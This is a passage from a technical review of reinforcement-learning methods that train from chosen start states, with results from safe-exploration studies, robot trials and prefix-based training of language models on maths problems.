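The verifier rounds outwards, so each piece contains every state the policy could reach and sometimes a few it could not. If no piece leaves the safe region, this proves the policy is safe up to the time limit. A piece that does leave may be a false alarm. On CartPole, König and colleagues rechecked the start states behind 21 alarms in smaller pieces. In 16 cases, every smaller piece stayed safe beyond the step where the alarm had occurred. Some training starts may therefore have been less dangerous than the verifier indicated, though they still helped.

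König and colleagues compared VESPA with an otherwise identical loop that trained only from ordinary starts. Both versions used the verifier to decide whether to keep each new policy, so any difference in the results comes from the start states.

| Result | Before | Ordinary starts only | With counterexample starts |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| CartPole: verified safe steps after 2 rounds | 63.8 | at least 74.5 | at least 85.1 |
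| CartPole: verified safe steps at the end | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| CartPole: average return, out of 500 | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| MountainCar: runs with a proof of success | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

The CartPole figures are averages over 48 runs per version. The counterexamples mainly saved time, since the version without them needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs of matching runs and behind in 5. By the end, the version without counterexamples had improved about three quarters as much as VESPA.

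The final CartPole numbers are minimums because 40 of the VESPA runs and 26 of the others ended when the verifier ran out of memory. No policy was proved safe for the full 200 steps. More memory might widen the gap between the two versions or close it.

The safer CartPole policies also kept the pole up for less time on average. König and colleagues suggest that this is because retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. But retraining had that cutoff both with and without counterexamples, so the cutoff alone does not explain why the return fell by 73 with them and only 19 without. The median return with counterexamples was still 492, so a minority of runs did much worse than the rest.

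The MountainCar result is stronger because 53 policies were proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start position. However, this requirement did not involve avoiding a hazard. VESPA traced each failure back all 200 steps to the beginning of the episode, so its special starts were ordinary start positions from which the proof still failed. The result supports practising from weak starting points but provides no evidence about starting close to an accident.

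VESPA needs exact equations for how the environment behaves, and the computing resources needed for verification grow quickly with the size of the policy and the number of state variables. Verification ran out of memory even on CartPole, which has only four state variables.

### Danger that practice can reduce

Larger problems need a check that takes less computation. *Statistical model checking* runs the current policy many times from a state and estimates how often it succeeds, with a known margin of error. Researchers at Saarland University used these estimates to decide where an agent should train, at first choosing only from the task's own start states. *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022) extended this to states the agent had visited during training. Müller considers several ways of choosing these states, including one based on crashes.

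A later version, called RARE, adds an estimate of how much the agent could still improve. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, keep an archive of visited states that are unfamiliar or whose estimated values look wrong. Every 10,000 episodes, they pause training and evaluate the policy from each archived state. They then calculate

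regret(s) = best result so far near s − current result from s

where the result can be the probability of reaching the goal. If the method has no earlier result from nearby, it assumes that a perfect one is possible.

Regret separates states where the agent performs badly from states where no policy could do well. Suppose the road is so slippery in one narrow passage that even the best policy gets through only 40% of the time, and the agent manages 38%. In another place, the agent succeeds 70% of the time but could reach 95%. Choosing start states by failure rate would favour the narrow passage, where the agent can gain two percentage points, while choosing them by regret would favour the other place, where it can gain 25. A state beyond the point of no return has a failure rate of 100% but a true regret of zero.

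One variant of RARE uses regret to choose start states. Its weight on archived states rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the agent gets better from the task's own start states. The low initial weight keeps the agent from forgetting the real task while it still performs poorly from those states. Another variant chooses archived start states at random and uses regret to decide which stored experience the agent learns from.

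Gros and colleagues tested both variants on Racetrack maps where the car's controls failed 25% or 50% of the time. On their main example map, RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.50 for ordinary deep Q-learning. RARE also did better on another difficult map, but had no clear advantage on an easier one. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, ordinary Q-learning never found the goal, and RARE did better than Go-Explore.

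Gros and colleagues then removed the regret estimate, so the method favoured states with poor results whether or not the agent could improve there. On a map with narrow passages that no policy could cross reliably, this version trained too much in that region and performed worse overall. They designed the map to show this effect, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

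The averages leave out any training run that never reached the goal, which makes unreliable methods look better than they are. The evaluations also require many runs. Gros and colleagues wanted an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, which takes up to 738 runs per state by a standard statistical bound. A single evaluation of the 151 archived states on one of the maps could therefore need about 111,000 runs, more than the 100,000 episodes in all of training. The comparison with other methods counts only the training episodes and leaves out these evaluation runs.

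Gros and colleagues call their approach "risk-confronting exploration", in contrast to methods that steer an agent away from danger while it learns. They tested it only on grids. In a thesis from the same university, Scherer (2025) notes that RARE had so far been shown to work only in discrete settings.

### Practice against a known attack

A list of dangerous start states contains only dangers that people or programs have already found. Go is a severe test of whether practising from those states also protects against other dangers, because an opponent can deliberately search for new weaknesses.

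KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a much weaker program could beat it more than 97% of the time. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not recognise the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attack is simple enough for a strong human player to copy.

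KataGo's developers responded with a similar method. They constructed positions of this kind by hand and started some of the program's training games from them. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was to train KataGo against an attacker, train a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat. The other used a different type of neural network.

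Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, in which KataGo again lost a ring of stones. KataGo had learned from the practice to handle particular positions, but not how to judge in general whether a ring was in danger.

This is a harder test than most robots face, because hazards such as wet floors are not chosen to require the one manoeuvre that a robot has failed to learn. Practice on common accidents can therefore still prevent many of them. But the Go results show that success from the practised start states is weak evidence of success from others, even when a human would consider the failures similar. VESPA partly avoids this problem by searching again for failures after every round of training, but it can do so only because its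 policies are small and the equations of motion are known.

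## Simulation and robot trials on avoiding risky states during learning

In a simulator, an agent can start next to a hazard and fail thousands of times. On a physical machine, each failure can cause damage or injury, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the agent out of risky states while it learns. They have tested most of these methods only in simulation, where they can count failures safely.

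### Changing the objective or the exploration

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores.

Instead of maximising the average return, an agent can maximise its worst outcome, weigh return against risk, or obey a constraint. An example by Heger illustrates the worst-case approach. One policy earns about 311 on average but sometimes only 44, while another always earns about 310. An ordinary agent chooses the higher average, and a worst-case agent chooses the steady 310. Heger's version of Q-learning uses the update

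Q(s, a) ← min [ Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Gaskett tested a method in which value estimates can fall but never rise. The starting values therefore have to be high, and one unlucky outcome can lower an estimate permanently. Gaskett found the method extremely pessimistic on a cliff task with random movements.

Some methods change how the agent explores but keep the same objective. Some of these give the agent outside knowledge, such as starting values, demonstrations or a teacher's advice. Others use a measure of risk to choose which actions to try. These methods overlap with those that change the objective, because changing the objective also changes how the agent explores.

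*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) still uses a similar division, between putting safety into the objective and changing the agent's actions from outside. But the 2015 classification predates most of the methods below. The teachers it describes give advice, whereas newer systems learn a second policy that takes control, or move the learner to a different state. The classification also doesn't separate methods that have to cause accidents before they can prevent them from methods that start with enough knowledge to avoid them, a difference that can matter more than any other on a physical machine.

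### Penalising cost

The most common way to change the objective is Lagrangian training, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the return and adjusts the size of the penalty during learning. Write J_c(π) for the expected total cost of a policy and ξ for the limit. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − ξ ]

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the penalty weight λ:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η [ J_c(π) − ξ ] )

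where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 more than the safe route but ends in a crash 20% of the time, and the limit on crashes is 2%. The robot prefers the shortcut until the expected penalty, 0.2λ, reaches 1, so the penalty per crash, λ, has to rise to 5. If λ starts at 0 and the step size η is 1, each update adds 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, and 28 updates are needed. With 50 trips per update, the robot crashes about 280 times before it gives up the shortcut.

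After that, λ falls by 0.02 per update until the robot prefers the short cut again. In the long run the robot takes it in one round out of ten, so its average crash rate is exactly 2%. This average meets the limit, even though the robot's policy at any moment has a crash rate of either 20% or zero.

A larger step size shortens the early phase. With η = 10, the phase lasts only three updates and about 30 crashes, but λ also reacts more strongly to random variation in the measured cost. Starting λ at a high value has limited benefit, because an agent that has never crashed still estimates the cost of the short cut as zero, which makes the penalty zero for any λ.

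Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, make the same point about learning the cost from violations. They add that a single policy has to serve two conflicting aims, exploring to learn the task and avoiding violations. When they tested penalty methods on extracting a block from among others, the results depended heavily on λ.

### Turning back in time

An agent can also have a second policy that steps in. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to bring the agent back to where attempts normally begin. MEDAL uses a return policy in a similar way to avoid manual resets. In Leave No Trace, the reset policy's value estimates also determine which actions the forward policy may take:

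1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm looks up the reset policy's Q value for that action. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value estimates the probability of getting back.
3. If the value is below a threshold Q_min, the algorithm aborts the attempt. The agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails to bring the agent back in a set number of attempts, someone has to reset the environment by hand. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a *hard reset*.

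The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, so the method trains several Q functions from different random initial weights and compares their outputs. A cautious version aborts if any output is below the threshold, and a bold version aborts only if all of them are.

In a small grid, a threshold of 0.4 led to 78% fewer hard resets than a threshold of 0, and the agent took no longer to solve the task. In a simulated task where an arm could knock a puck out of its own reach, the method learned more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. For a two-legged runner near a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned a much higher final reward. The aborts helped here because the runner spent less time stuck.

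The agent still has to get stuck sometimes, because the reset policy learns that a state is irreversible only by failing to return from it. Requiring a full return is also stricter than requiring safety, since a robot that slices a loaf of bread does no harm but cannot restore the loaf. The method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

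Thananjeyan and colleagues drop the requirement to return to the start. Their recovery policy only has to bring the agent to a nearby state with low risk. A *safety critic* estimates that risk with the rule

Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ_risk × (expected Q_risk at the next step)

where c(s) is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. If the critic's estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy acts instead.

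Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and the agent is certain to hit an obstacle if it carries on. The risk is 0.8 one step before the collision, 0.33 five steps before and 0.26 six steps before. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over when the collision is five steps away. That would be early enough for the Racetrack car at a speed of 8, which has to start avoiding a crash four or five steps ahead. With a threshold of 0.5, the recovery policy would take over when the collision is three steps away, which is too late.

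Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, they made these recordings by starting the agent in various places and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. They used starts close to failure, much as ε-retrain does, but to train the part of the system that prevents failures.

Suppose the task policy proposes moving left into a wall, and the recovery policy takes control and moves right instead. If the algorithm records only the move to the right, the task policy never learns what follows from its proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had produced it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

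Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Their measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

and Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the best alternative. This measure can favour an agent that does very little. Ten successes with no violations score 11, while 100 successes with nine violations score 10.1. However, Recovery RL generally completed about as many tasks as the other methods, so its higher scores came mainly from having fewer violations. Most of the alternatives also used the same critic, trained on the same recordings, which makes this good evidence for using the critic to switch policies and not only to penalise one.

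Performance on the block task was much worse without the recordings, though 1,000 recorded steps worked well in place of the usual 20,000. Stopping the critic and the recovery policy from learning further during the task did less harm. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it.

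The two policies can also work against each other. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives forward, the recovery policy drives back, and the robot can remain at the edge of the risky zone indefinitely, even after both policies have finished training. The paper addresses this by adding an extra reward in risky states when the task policy proposes an action close to the recovery action, which significantly reduced violations in its navigation tests.

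The safety critic learns from a policy that moves at random. Such a policy can crash in places where a careful one would not, so the critic may classify too many states as dangerous.

### Guarantees for a learned shield

A *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Early shields needed a model of the environment in advance. Recovery RL instead learns from data but has no formal guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli combine the two approaches in RECREG.

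RECREG trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy that minimises the probability of a violation. The shield allows an action only if

P(violation after taking the action and then following the backup policy) < ε_t

where ε_t is the risk allowed at step t. Recovery RL instead estimates the risk of continuing with the mixture of task and recovery policies. Suppose the robot is near an edge, the backup policy would fail 0.1% of the time from there, and the mixture would fail 5% of the time. With a threshold of 1%, Recovery RL intervenes, while RECREG lets the robot continue because the backup policy can still rescue it.

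The allowed risks have to add up to no more than a total ε for the episode. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, an equal split allows a risk of only 0.0005 per step, which is usually too cautious. Goodall and Belardinelli prefer to subtract the immediate risk of each step from the remaining budget. They prove that the shielded agent violates the constraint with probability at most ε, provided that the backup policy is safe enough from every start state and the shield calculates the risks correctly. When that second condition holds depends on what the agent knows:

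| Version | Knowledge of the environment | When the guarantee applies |
|:--|:--|:--|
| Exact | The probability of every outcome of every action | From the first episode |
| Model-based | Learned by counting outcomes | After enough visits to every state-action pair |
| Model-free | None, as the agent learns the risks directly | In the limit |

The number of visits the model-based version needs to each state-action pair grows as (H/ε′)² |S| times a logarithm, where H is the number of steps within which any danger must appear and ε′ is smaller than the risk allowed per step. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, this is 100 million visits per pair, before including the logarithm and constants. The theorem's requirement includes pairs that lead to violations, so an agent that learns its model from scratch would have to try dangerous actions very often before the guarantee applied.

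RECREG also differs in giving each rejected action a value of zero, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it. This works as a penalty only if rewards are never negative, as the convergence proof assumes.

The constraint can depend on past events as well as the current state. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine that picks up a diver must surface within 30 steps. RECREG adds a small counter to the state, so the state again includes everything relevant about the past.

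On small simulated tasks with ten runs per method, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all cases. The exceptions were mainly in the larger tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact version with ProbShield, another method that needs to know all the probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
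| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG had the higher return on every task. Each method fell short of the required safety level once, by no more than the measurement error.

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli used a version with neural networks, for which the guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough. Over five runs, it earned more reward than the alternatives and had few violations. One of the two constraints was close to ordinary good play, and an unconstrained agent also seldom broke it, so the rule about surfacing within 30 steps is the better test.

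### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) collects all its data with a separate *behaviour policy* that stays in a safe set of states, whereas the methods so far let the learning policy act until something stops it. The behaviour policy does not have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the agent to learn from them. It can be a hand-written controller or a network trained on safe recordings.

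An agent that never sees a dangerous action has no evidence that the action is bad. Suppose it has two actions. The safe one leads to a return of −3, and the fatal one keeps its starting value of 0 because nobody ever tries it. Ordinary Q-learning prefers the fatal action. Lim and colleagues prevent this by tying the new policy to the behaviour policy π_b:

π(a | s) is proportional to π_b(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

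where τ controls how closely the new policy follows the old one. The Q values use a similarly weighted average in place of the usual maximum.

The mathematics requires every action to have a small positive probability under π_b, at least in the calculation. If π_b gives the fatal action 1% and τ is 1, the new policy takes it 17% of the time. With τ = 10 this falls to 1.3%, but the agent is then less able to depart from the behaviour policy to gain reward. Starting the fatal action's estimated value at −10 instead of 0 reduces its probability to about one in 100,000, even with τ = 1.

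In Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, this method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning on the same data. Both eventually outperformed the behaviour policy. In CartPole with two actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most alternatives failed or were unstable. Among policies with similar returns, its policies generally tilted the pole less. It did worse when the actions were continuous and the behaviour policy came from recordings. Each result is an average over five runs.

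The problem in the two-action example does not arise in either of these tasks, because their rewards are never negative, so an untried action with a value of 0 does not look attractive. Lim and colleagues also accept that a practical behaviour policy may have a small chance of reaching unsafe states. The method does not correct such a policy, so training is only as safe as the policy it begins with.

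### Exploring around a cautious policy

A known safe policy can also serve as a fallback while a new policy explores further. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this in a method called SOOPER. The safe policy, which they call the *prior*, comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each step, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + worst-case cost of taking the action and then following the prior < ξ

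Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 6. The new policy may act if the predicted further cost is 3, but the prior takes over at once if it is 5. The check at the previous step ensured that the prior can finish within the limit.

The prediction has to allow for errors in the agent's model of the environment, so SOOPER adds a cost wherever the model is uncertain. This added cost shrinks as the agent collects data, and the new policy can act more often.

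The new policy trains inside the learned model, where it can violate the constraint without doing harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would collect from that point. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the takeover when another route would bring more reward. A bonus for uncertain states encourages the agent to collect data that will improve the model.

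Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the policies used during training meet the cost limit. They also prove that the average loss of reward compared with the best allowed policy shrinks towards zero. The proof requires known smoothness constants and reliable error bounds on the model. The prior must also have an expected cost no higher than that of the best allowed policy from every state, including states the prior would never visit. The limit applies to expected total cost, so, like the earlier expected-cost constraint, it allows an occasional accident.

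SOOPER met the cost limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks, where the physics differed from the physics used to train the prior. It did at least as well as any other method that met the limit. It also improved on a prior trained from two million recorded steps, and on one that controlled a cart and pole from camera images.

### Teachers that move the learner

A rescuer can also change the state directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) give a teacher a set of *interventions*. Each intervention has a list of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one. The teacher does not need to know how to do the task. Turchetta and colleagues compare the teacher to a parent who fits training wheels to a child's bicycle and later takes them off.

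Training is safe if the trigger states include every unsafe state and the learner cannot reach an unsafe state without passing through a trigger state first. But a learner could come to rely on the rescues, so the algorithm also limits how often the learner may need them. Suppose the real task allows failure in 5% of episodes. If the learner needs rescuing in at most 4% of episodes and fails despite the teacher in at most 1%, it will meet the limit without the teacher, even if every rescue becomes a failure.

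Where the teacher puts the learner after a rescue affects what the learner learns. In a larger version of Frozen Lake, sending the learner back to the start every time kept it from exploring far enough to reach the goal. Moving it back by a single step let it find the goal, but its performance then stopped improving, because such mistakes can't be undone in the real task. The best teacher began with single-step rescues and later switched to sending the learner back to the start.

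Turchetta and colleagues also ran experiments in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad surrounded by rough ground. The "narrow" intervention makes the pad easier to find but keeps the learner out of much of the space, while the "wide" one is closer to the real task. Each row gives averages for ten learners.

| Intervention | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards | Failed landings afterwards |
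|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The combined schedule almost eliminated failures during training and only slightly reduced final performance. It also worked for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller network. However, about one landing in ten still failed after training, so avoiding crashes during training did not make the final policy safe.

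The teacher's rescues in this task would be difficult to carry out in reality, because they put the spacecraft in a safe position and set its speed to zero. A simulator can do this by changing a few numbers. Stall prevention in an aircraft is a more realistic example, because it can override the pilot using the aircraft's own controls.

The teacher also has to learn its schedule by first training other learners, 30 of them in Frozen Lake. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) avoids this preparation by using rules of thumb to adjust the agent's safety budget during training.

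A safety policy that the agent learns in advance can replace the teacher. In *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a policy to return to a stable condition, such as a pole standing upright. A second policy then learns to reach many goals, and the safety policy takes over when the agent may soon be unable to recover. The algorithm calculates this risk by averaging the worst 10% of its estimates.

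In 12 runs on a version of CartPole, the agent made at most 27 mistakes per run during this second phase, and in nine runs with a simulated drone it made at most seven. Some runs had none. The CartPole agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent that ignored safety, while with the drone the two kinds of agent performed almost equally well. In one failed CartPole episode, the estimates disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had not trained enough in those states.

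### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

Some of these methods have to enter dangerous states before they can learn to avoid them, while others rely on knowledge that someone has supplied. Published failure counts often leave out the stage in which the agent or its designer acquired this knowledge, so they are hard to compare.

| Method | How it learns what is dangerous | Possible failures outside the main count |
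|:--|:--|:--|
| Lagrangian training | Its own violations | None, if the count covers all of training |
| Leave No Trace | Its own failed returns | None |
| Recovery RL | Recorded violations, then its own | Those in the recordings |
| Wang and colleagues | A random policy's violations | Those before task training |
| RECREG, learned versions | Its own experience | Those before the last 100 training episodes, in the small tasks |
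| RECREG, exact version | Known probabilities | As above, but the guarantee applies from the start |
| Safe-Support Q-Learning | A supplied behaviour policy | Those made while preparing that policy |
| SOOPER | A simulator or recorded data | Those in the simulator or the recordings |
| Curriculum induction | Supplied trigger states | Those of learners used to tune the teacher |
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | A pretrained safety policy | Those in pretraining |

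Uncounted failures do no harm in a simulator, but they matter when the simulator is too inaccurate and the first stage has to run on the real machine. Recovery RL reduces the harm by having a person supervise the early violations. This is practical for a slow robot arm touching a plastic obstacle, but not for a car at full speed.

If the supplied behaviour policy, prior or trigger states do not account for a hazard, the agent may discover it by accident. This approach relies on assumptions similar to those of the seed-and-expand methods, but the designer supplies a safe way of behaving instead of a set of states known to be safe.

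### Trials on physical robots

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci Research Kit, a delicate and expensive surgical robot. The robot had to use images from an overhead camera to move the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Each episode began at one of two positions. They compared Recovery RL with a Lagrangian method and an agent that ignored safety, running each method three times. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the better of the other two.

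The main paper reports only this ratio, and the separate counts of successes and violations are in a supplement. Data collection also included deliberate movements towards obstacles. The trial therefore shows that data from dangerous situations can reduce later violations on a physical robot, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn without any violations. Each method was run only three times, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

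Wendl and colleagues used a small remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, with delays in its steering and position tracking. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and the car then trained in the real world. They repeated the whole process with five random seeds. The final policy earned about twice as much reward as the prior, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

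This is the more direct test of safe exploration, because the car began with a cautious policy and did not need to practise collisions on the track. However, the car could have hit tyres and still kept its average cost below the limit. Even if each of the five runs had stayed within the limit, the true chance of a run exceeding it could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

Other robot trials adjust only a few settings of an existing controller, such as how strongly it corrects an error. The usual safe method expands outwards from a setting known to work, so, like the agent in the row of eight cells, it cannot cross an unsafe gap. If settings 4 and 5 are unsafe, a search that starts at 2 never reaches 6 to 8, even if those are safe.

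*GoSafe* (2021) crosses such gaps by searching over initial conditions as well as settings. During safe runs, it learns from which states a known controller can recover. It can then try setting 7 directly and switch back to the known controller if the robot is about to leave those states. If it tries setting 5 instead, the switch happens before the robot fails. Bad settings can often be interrupted this way because the robot usually passes through recoverable states before failing.

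In 2023, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues extended this idea to robots with more state variables with GoSafeOpt, which they tested on a physical robot arm. GoSafeOpt can find better settings than a search confined to the region around the seed. But Wendl and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can usually adjust only a few parameters, far fewer than a neural network has, and typically don't account for how one decision in an episode affects the next.

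## Experiments and reports from language-model training

Researchers can return a language model to an earlier point in its answer with almost no effort, whereas putting a racing car back in front of the tyres takes a person or a second policy. They have used this mainly to train models on maths and coding problems, where a program can check the answer, and more recently to train models to refuse harmful requests.

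### Text as a state

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a Markov decision process whose start state is the question, or *prompt*. The reward is sparse, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else.

Since the state is just the text so far, the trainer can reset the model exactly by feeding in the prompt and part of an answer (a *prefix*). The trainer can also use a prefix the model would almost never write, such as half of another model's solution or a badly flawed argument.

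### When every attempt fails

Many language models learn reasoning through GRPO, a policy-gradient method that does without a learned value function. For each problem, the model makes a group of G attempts, and attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = r_i − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G

If two attempts out of eight are right, each of those has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

If all eight attempts fail, the group average is 0 and so is every advantage. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, even though the model has used computing time to generate eight long answers. A group in which every attempt succeeds also contributes nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce an all-wrong group more than 99% of the time. An agent that starts at the entrance of the twenty-step corridor has the same difficulty.

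### Why a rate near one half teaches most

A correct prefix makes the problem easier. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. The table shows what happens when the trainer supplies some of the steps and the model makes eight attempts at the rest. The last column counts the pairs of one right and one wrong attempt available for comparison.

| Steps supplied | Chance of success | Groups with both right and wrong attempts | Average number of right–wrong pairs |
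|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| 0 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 17% | 77% | 7.8 |
| 18 | 49% | 99% | 14.0 |
| 19 | 70% | 94% | 11.8 |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

In a group of G attempts with a success rate of p, the average number of pairs containing one success and one failure is G(G − 1)p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2. Beliaev (2026) gives this argument in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, along with a similar one about the size of the gradient, but accepts that neither is a proof.

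Better evidence comes from a test in which Beliaev trained the same model with seven target rates. Accuracy on new problems was 48.2% with a target of 50%, compared with 41.9% for a target of 12.5% and 43.8% for 87.5%. Targets of 37.5% and 62.5% came within two points of the best, which is too small a difference to establish from single runs. A target of 50% is therefore a sensible default, though targets between 37.5% and 62.5% may work about as well.

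Real solutions do not get easier to complete as smoothly as the one in the table. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted success rate against prefix length for five hard problems. The rate stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as the name of the right theorem, and then jumped.

### Prefixes from earlier solutions

Setlur and colleagues call their method PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 maths problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and added each opening portion to the problem as a prefix. The training set was these 3,000 prefixed problems plus the 1,000 originals. The update excludes the prefix tokens and trains the model only on how it continues.

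A common alternative is to train the model to imitate the correct solutions first and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. In the reported experiments, imitation left the model with very little variety in its answers, which made later exploration harder. The pretrained policy discussed earlier, which almost always went left, had the same weakness.

In all the main tests, the model received the original problem with no prefix. With equal computation, including the computation used to find the solutions, PrefixRL finished 45 percentage points ahead on the training problems with Llama and 30 points ahead with Qwen3-4B. It matched the best alternative with about half the computation.

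The model had seen large parts of the solutions to those problems, so results on new problems are more convincing. Llama's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT, another competition.

Adding prefixed problems changes the training objective, but Setlur and colleagues prove that this does no harm at the optimum if every prefix comes from a correct solution and some policy in the class can produce all of those solutions. That policy scores full marks with and without the prefix, so any policy that is best on the mixture must also be best on the original problems. No such policy existed in the corridor with side rooms, where the extra starts did harm. Setlur and colleagues also construct a case where ordinary training needs exponentially more attempts as answers get longer, while learning from the longest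 prefix to the shortest, much like a reverse curriculum, avoids this growth.

Training only on prefixed problems also improved accuracy on the original problems, a surprising result that the proof does not explain. With a tabular policy, practising the second half of a solution would leave the first half unchanged, but the neural network's shared parameters carried the improvement over to the first half. Accuracy on the original problems took longer to improve when all the training prefixes were very long.

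The model also wasn't just copying the prefixes. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's continuations used it at first. That share fell steadily during training, while a different theorem, which fewer than 2% of answers had used, became more common. The answers written without a prefix changed in the same way.

PrefixRL cuts its prefixes from correct solutions, so it needs at least one for each problem and can't be applied to a problem that no available model or person has solved. The solution can come from a model other than the one being trained, since prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own.

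### Changing the prefix during training

A prefix that gives a 50% success rate at the start of training may give 90% later, because the model improves. Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, therefore keeps adjusting the length:

1. Before training, measure how often the model succeeds with prefixes of several lengths. Choose a shared length that gives a rate of about 50%.
2. Lengthen the prefix for harder problems and shorten it for easier ones, by up to 15% of the solution.
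3. Every ten updates, measure the recent success rate and move the shared length towards the value that should bring it back to 50%.
4. In the last fifth of training, lower the maximum length steadily to zero.

For step 3, suppose the model succeeded 62% of the time with 60% of the solution supplied and 56% of the time with 55% supplied. A straight line through those two points reaches a 50% success rate at 50% supplied, so the next length is 50% of the solution.

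Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard maths problems. Each method had the same budget of roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The table gives the percentage of problems that the model solved on a single attempt, with no prefix.

| Method | New problems of the same kind | MATH-500 | AIME |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Before training | 22.8 | 57.8 | 6.5 |
| GRPO without prefixes | 30.1 | 63.7 | 10.1 |
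| Fixed prefixes, as in PrefixRL | 36.2 | 65.4 | 13.7 |
| One shrinking prefix length for all problems | 36.8 | 67.4 | 13.5 |
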